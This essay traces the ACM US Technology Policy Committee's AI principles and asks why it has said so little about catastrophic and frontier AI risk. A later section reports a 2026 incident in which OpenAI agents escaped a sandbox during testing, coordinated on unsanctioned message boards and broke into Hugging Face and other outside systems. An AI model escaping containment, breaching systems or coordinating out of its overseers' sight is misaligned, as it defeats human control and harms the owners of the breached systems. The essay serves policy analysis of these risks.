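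ACM's principles suit this use better than many others because they are more technical. Hagendorff found genuinely technical explanations in only two of the 21 guidelines he reviewed. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022), Rueß, of the German research institute fortiss, compared the 2017 principles, which he mistakenly credited to ACM's Code, with a list drawn up for the European Commission. He judged ACM's more technically phrased and so apparently better suited to automated checks. A program could confirm that a bank had stored the inputs and model version for every loan decision. Checking for "societal and environmental wellbeing", one of the European headings, would be much harder. But Rueß did not try such a check, and he wrote that adequate tools for automated compliance audits did not yet exist.

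Rueß also thought the principles needed revision for what he called embodied systems, increasingly autonomous machines and software that learn as they act in the world. In one of his examples, a customer orders custom-made sneakers, and a changing group of production and delivery services, some of them autonomous, bid for parts of the job. Such an arrangement may have no clearly identifiable institution to hold responsible, and Rueß suggested that the systems themselves might eventually have to be held responsible for their actions. He also doubted that the data provenance principle would work, because a system that never stops learning has no finished set of training data to describe.

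The 2022 statement, published seven months later, deals with part of this. Baeza-Yates and Matthews wanted organizations to collect evidence of a system's soundness throughout its life and to take responsibility for the entire system as deployed, not just its parts. They kept that responsibility with "public and private bodies" rather than machines. This was a good choice, because a bank that could hold its software responsible would have the excuse that the accountability principle has ruled out since 2017.

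## What the committee has said about catastrophic and frontier AI risk, 2023 to 2026

ACM's principles suit disputes between one person and one institution, such as a loan applicant and a lender. Since 2023, much of the argument about AI policy has concerned catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass casualties or people losing control of AI systems. Most of the worry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. USTPC has published little that clearly deals with either subject, although it helped write a strong warning in 2023.

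### A warning and thirteen principles

In the introduction to the 2023 generative AI principles, which ACM SIGAI reproduced, the US and European committees warned that generative AI had the "potential to cause significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice". They called for great care at every stage, beginning with research and design.

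Other groups were issuing stronger warnings at the time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ACM's committees published their principles four weeks later. The principles didn't define catastrophic harm, and they mostly listed familiar concerns such as accuracy, bias, privacy, ownership and jobs. They also listed security and deception, but not weapons or loss of control.

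Four of the thirteen principles were new and cover limits on use, ownership, control of personal data, and the correction of errors. The committees adapted another four from the 2022 statement and carried over its remaining five unchanged. None of the thirteen is about keeping control of a system that acts against its operators' wishes, preventing people from using a model to kill on a large scale, testing models for dangerous abilities, or limiting how powerful a model a company may train.

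The principle on limits of use comes closest. BigDATAwire reported that the committees wanted every high-risk system to have a "human in the loop", a person who can step in. They also wanted a clear consensus among the people concerned that its benefits would substantially outweigh its harms. Read literally, the consensus requirement is demanding, since nothing like a consensus exists on the benefits of the most powerful models. But the principle applies to operating a system, so a company could train a far more capable model than any before it without breaking this rule.

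Matthews told BigDATAwire that regulators should concentrate on systems with the "highest severity, highest probability of consequence" and require risk management for them. A bank's lending model meets both conditions, because a wrongful refusal does real damage and a bank making thousands of decisions will surely get some wrong. Catastrophic risk is clearly severe, but experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Regulators might therefore leave it out if they required both conditions, but might rank it first if they multiplied severity by probability. BigDATAwire noted that ACM had not joined other groups in calling for a pause in AI research, although Matthews thought the "Wild West" approach in the United States could not continue.

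### Seven AI documents in one year

Medsker's annual report for July 2023 to June 2024 is the clearest record of the committee's work. Seven of the eleven policy products he lists concern AI.

| Date | Addressed to | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 7, 2023 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | National AI priorities |
| August 7, 2023 | Food and Drug Administration | AI in developing drugs and biological products |
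| October 6, 2023 | The public | Systems for detecting AI-generated content |
| October 15, 2023 | Federal Election Commission | Fraudulent misrepresentation and AI in political campaigns |
| October 24, 2023 | Departments of State and Commerce | The G7's principles for advanced AI |
| November 29, 2023 | Copyright Office | AI and copyright |
| December 5, 2023 | Office of Management and Budget | Federal agencies' own use of AI |

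Only the committee's comments on the G7 principles clearly responded to a text about frontier AI. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, had drafted guidance for organizations developing advanced systems, "such as foundation models and generative AI", according to Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023). A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt for many purposes. Catastrophic risk would have been on topic in that consultation, but Medsker lists the committee's reply by title, which doesn't show whether the committee raised it. The comments on national AI priorities could also have covered catastrophic risk.

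Six of the seven documents went to federal bodies, which fits ACM's description of the committee as responding to requests for technical expertise. The subjects in the table therefore partly reflect what agencies wanted to know. The Copyright Office, for example, asked about copyright, so advice on biological weapons would have been largely irrelevant.

The exception, the statement on detection systems, better shows what the committee does on its own initiative. Schools, employers and media companies wanted software that could tell whether a person or a machine had produced a work. According to ACM's *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023), the committee considered none of the available systems reliable enough to be the sole basis for decisions that could alter someone's life or career. It accepted automatic rejection of images and other media only if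 wrongful rejections were exceedingly rare and people could appeal to a human. It generally opposed automatic rejection of text in high-stakes settings, including credit applications, even with an appeal.

Garfinkel, the lead author, expected the problem to last because anyone who built a detector that worked on today's AI content could use it to build a generator that evaded detection. He urged institutions to hold off on systems that automatically detect and discard such material, and said the statement added technical expertise to "the moral panic over the use of generative AI". Like USACM in 2017, he worried most that an institution would trust a machine's judgment and wrong someone who had no good way to object.

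All seven AI documents date from the second half of 2023. The committee's three products from the first half of 2024 were about secure software, privacy assessments and digital accessibility. It also held a webinar in April 2024, "Death by Algorithm", on lethal autonomous weapons. Medsker named no project on frontier AI in his plans for the following year, which included an AI policy summit co-hosted by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and possible participation in a United Nations conference on financing development.

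The committee's work after June 2024 is much harder to trace. Web searches for its products from 2025 and 2026 turn up none, but they evidently miss some, since AIhub cites products from 2025, including the warning about chatbots that manipulate minors. The committee may have written about frontier AI in those two years without attracting much notice, so a count for one year is not enough to establish what it said over three years.

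### The TechBriefs

The Technology Policy Council's TechBriefs, by contrast, are primarily meant to inform readers, not to advocate particular policies, according to Medsker. The council has published several on AI, including *Safer Algorithmic Systems* (January 2023), which the 2023 generative AI principles drew on.

The council's summer 2023 bulletin on generative AI, by David Leslie and Francesca Rossi, was more urgent in tone than most of USTPC's work. According to ACM SIGAI's summary, it described "multiple large-scale risks to individuals, society, and the planet" from the technology's rapid commercialization and called for a rapid, internationally coordinated response. The bulletin was meant to inform, but it also made recommendations. insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023) lists the main ones: regulation at every stage from design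 to deployment and across the whole supply chain, controls in proportion to the scale of the risk, and legal liability for irresponsible practices.

Regulation that begins at the design stage could cover a dangerous model before its release, while a limit on operating the model might not. But large-scale risks are not always catastrophic. One concern in the bulletin was that generative AI would concentrate economic power and put smaller companies, universities and public bodies at a disadvantage, which could affect millions of people without causing deaths.

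Over the next year, the council turned to more varied subjects, publishing bulletins on trusted AI, automated vehicles and data privacy. It also published one on governments' digital services, which ACM (2025) announced in October 2025. In June 2026 it published one on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That bulletin covers liability, security, transparency for consumers, and jobs. A month later, agents in a test broke into another company's systems, which made liability and security pressing questions for agentic AI.

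### Comparing the committee with a safety organization

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, works on the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It can be expected to have said more about that danger than the committee, which also has subcommittees on voting and accessibility. It is fairer to compare their responses to the same government request.

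In early 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had earlier consulted on AI accountability, asked for views on powerful models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. MIRI replied in March. Medsker's list of principal products for that year includes no reply from USTPC, though the subject suited a society of computer scientists. The list ends too early to show whether the committee commented on NIST's July 2024 draft guidance on misuse of such models.

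MIRI was also selective, telling NTIA in its filing that it generally leaves other AI risks aside. Its work is therefore of little use to a loan applicant, but few people would fault MIRI for this, because it states its specialty openly. USTPC claims a much wider remit, covering all public policy related to information technology except education and workforce issues. A gap in its work on AI therefore needs more explanation than a gap in MIRI's.

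### Break-ins and the debate over slowing down

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts that hundreds of the agents had coordinated through unsanctioned message boards. Another OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. In September, AI companies disclosed further incidents in which agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

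By then people were arguing about whether to slow AI development (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). President Trump had dismissed such warnings as a hoax earlier in September, but on September 29 he and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

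A news search finds no USTPC statement on any of these events. This is weak evidence that the committee was silent, because journalists seldom report on letters to federal agencies, and the committee may still be drafting something. It also tends to write when an agency asks for comments, and the federal steps that autumn gave it fewer obvious occasions to comment. They included a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", due to report within 120 days, and subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

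Other organizations with broad interests did take up the subject. Brookings, a general policy institute in Washington, brought together scholars from across its programs in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists discussed the break-ins while announcing a group of AI safety fellows, but it may be readier than most to think about catastrophe because it has worked on nuclear dangers since the 1940s.

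Medsker directs the STEP Collaborative, a George Mason University group that writes policy briefs on technology and ethics. In August 2026 the group posted GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a brief for policymakers and organizations in Virginia that opens with the Hugging Face break-in. *Agentic AI* treats the break-in as part of a wider pattern, reporting that 82% of US companies had seen AI agents behave unexpectedly, and calls the problem an "accountability gap". Accountability has been one of ACM's principles since 2017. The brief is not a USTPC document, and a university group doesn't need ACM management's approval. But the brief shows that people close to the committee could write about a frontier AI incident within weeks, using ideas the committee already had.

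ACM's existing principles have some bearing on the break-in. Under the accountability principle, OpenAI would be responsible for what its agents did even if it could not explain why. Auditability would help investigators work out which agents took part, if the company had kept good records. The independent checks in the 2022 statement might also cover an agent that can enter a healthcare system.

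These principles would be most useful after the damage was done. The rule about a human in the loop might have helped beforehand, but a company could argue that it doesn't apply to a system under test, which is not yet in operation. Medsker and Scallan had described 2025 as the year AI moved from testing to deployment, but the break-ins happened during tests. The thirteen principles don't set out how to contain an agent while its developers test what it can do.

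Liability would also be hard to settle. In 2023 Ravi Jain, another author of the principles, asked whether the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the service or the creator of the original content is responsible for what AI generates. He was discussing copyright and similar questions, and wanted an answer "pretty quickly". A break-in raises a similar problem if one company builds the model, another turns it into an agent, and a third runs the test.

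### Two ways to read the omission

The committee has not explained why it has written so little about catastrophic risk, so any account of its motives is an inference. On the less favorable reading, it has neglected severe risks in its own field. It became known through debates over cryptography, it has a subcommittee on security, and in February 2024 it advised the federal cybersecurity agency on designing secure software. Its members are better qualified than most people to judge whether a company isolated its test network properly. In 2023 it told policymakers that existing safeguards against catastrophic harm would probably fail, so it had some duty to suggest better ones.

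The other reading is that the committee, as a consensus body, has kept to harms its members can document and agree on. Medsker writes that it seeks "consensus policy positions firmly grounded in scientific and technology knowledge" while considering the diverse interests of ACM's members. Computer scientists disagree sharply about the risk of extinction from AI, and a statement that satisfied all of them might have little substance. The committee's record fits this explanation quite well. It has asked for a halt where it saw clear evidence of harm, as with facial recognition in 2020 and, more mildly, AI detectors in 2023. So a general dislike of pauses probably doesn't explain why it didn't join the calls for one in 2023.

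Some critics would go further and commend the committee for staying out of the argument. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (September 2026), Barrett urged readers to treat technology executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. He objected that Altman and Amodei describe their products as an existential threat while presenting themselves as "passive witnesses" to a danger that someone else should prevent. On this view, the committee does better to keep asking which institution is responsible.

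Barrett's argument doesn't justify silence about the break-ins, though. He thought the public's fear was understandable, and pointed to the July hack and to an Anthropic report on criminals and state-sponsored groups that had used the company's models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. He was criticizing executives who avoid responsibility, so a USTPC statement on who should answer for an escaped agent would have supported his criticism.

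The consensus explanation is therefore more convincing for 2023 than for late 2026. In 2023, loss of control was mostly a forecast, and a cautious committee could reasonably leave it to others. By the autumn of 2026, real break-ins had occurred, with identifiable companies and victims. The committee could then recommend rules for isolating agents during tests and reporting their escapes without taking a position on human extinction.
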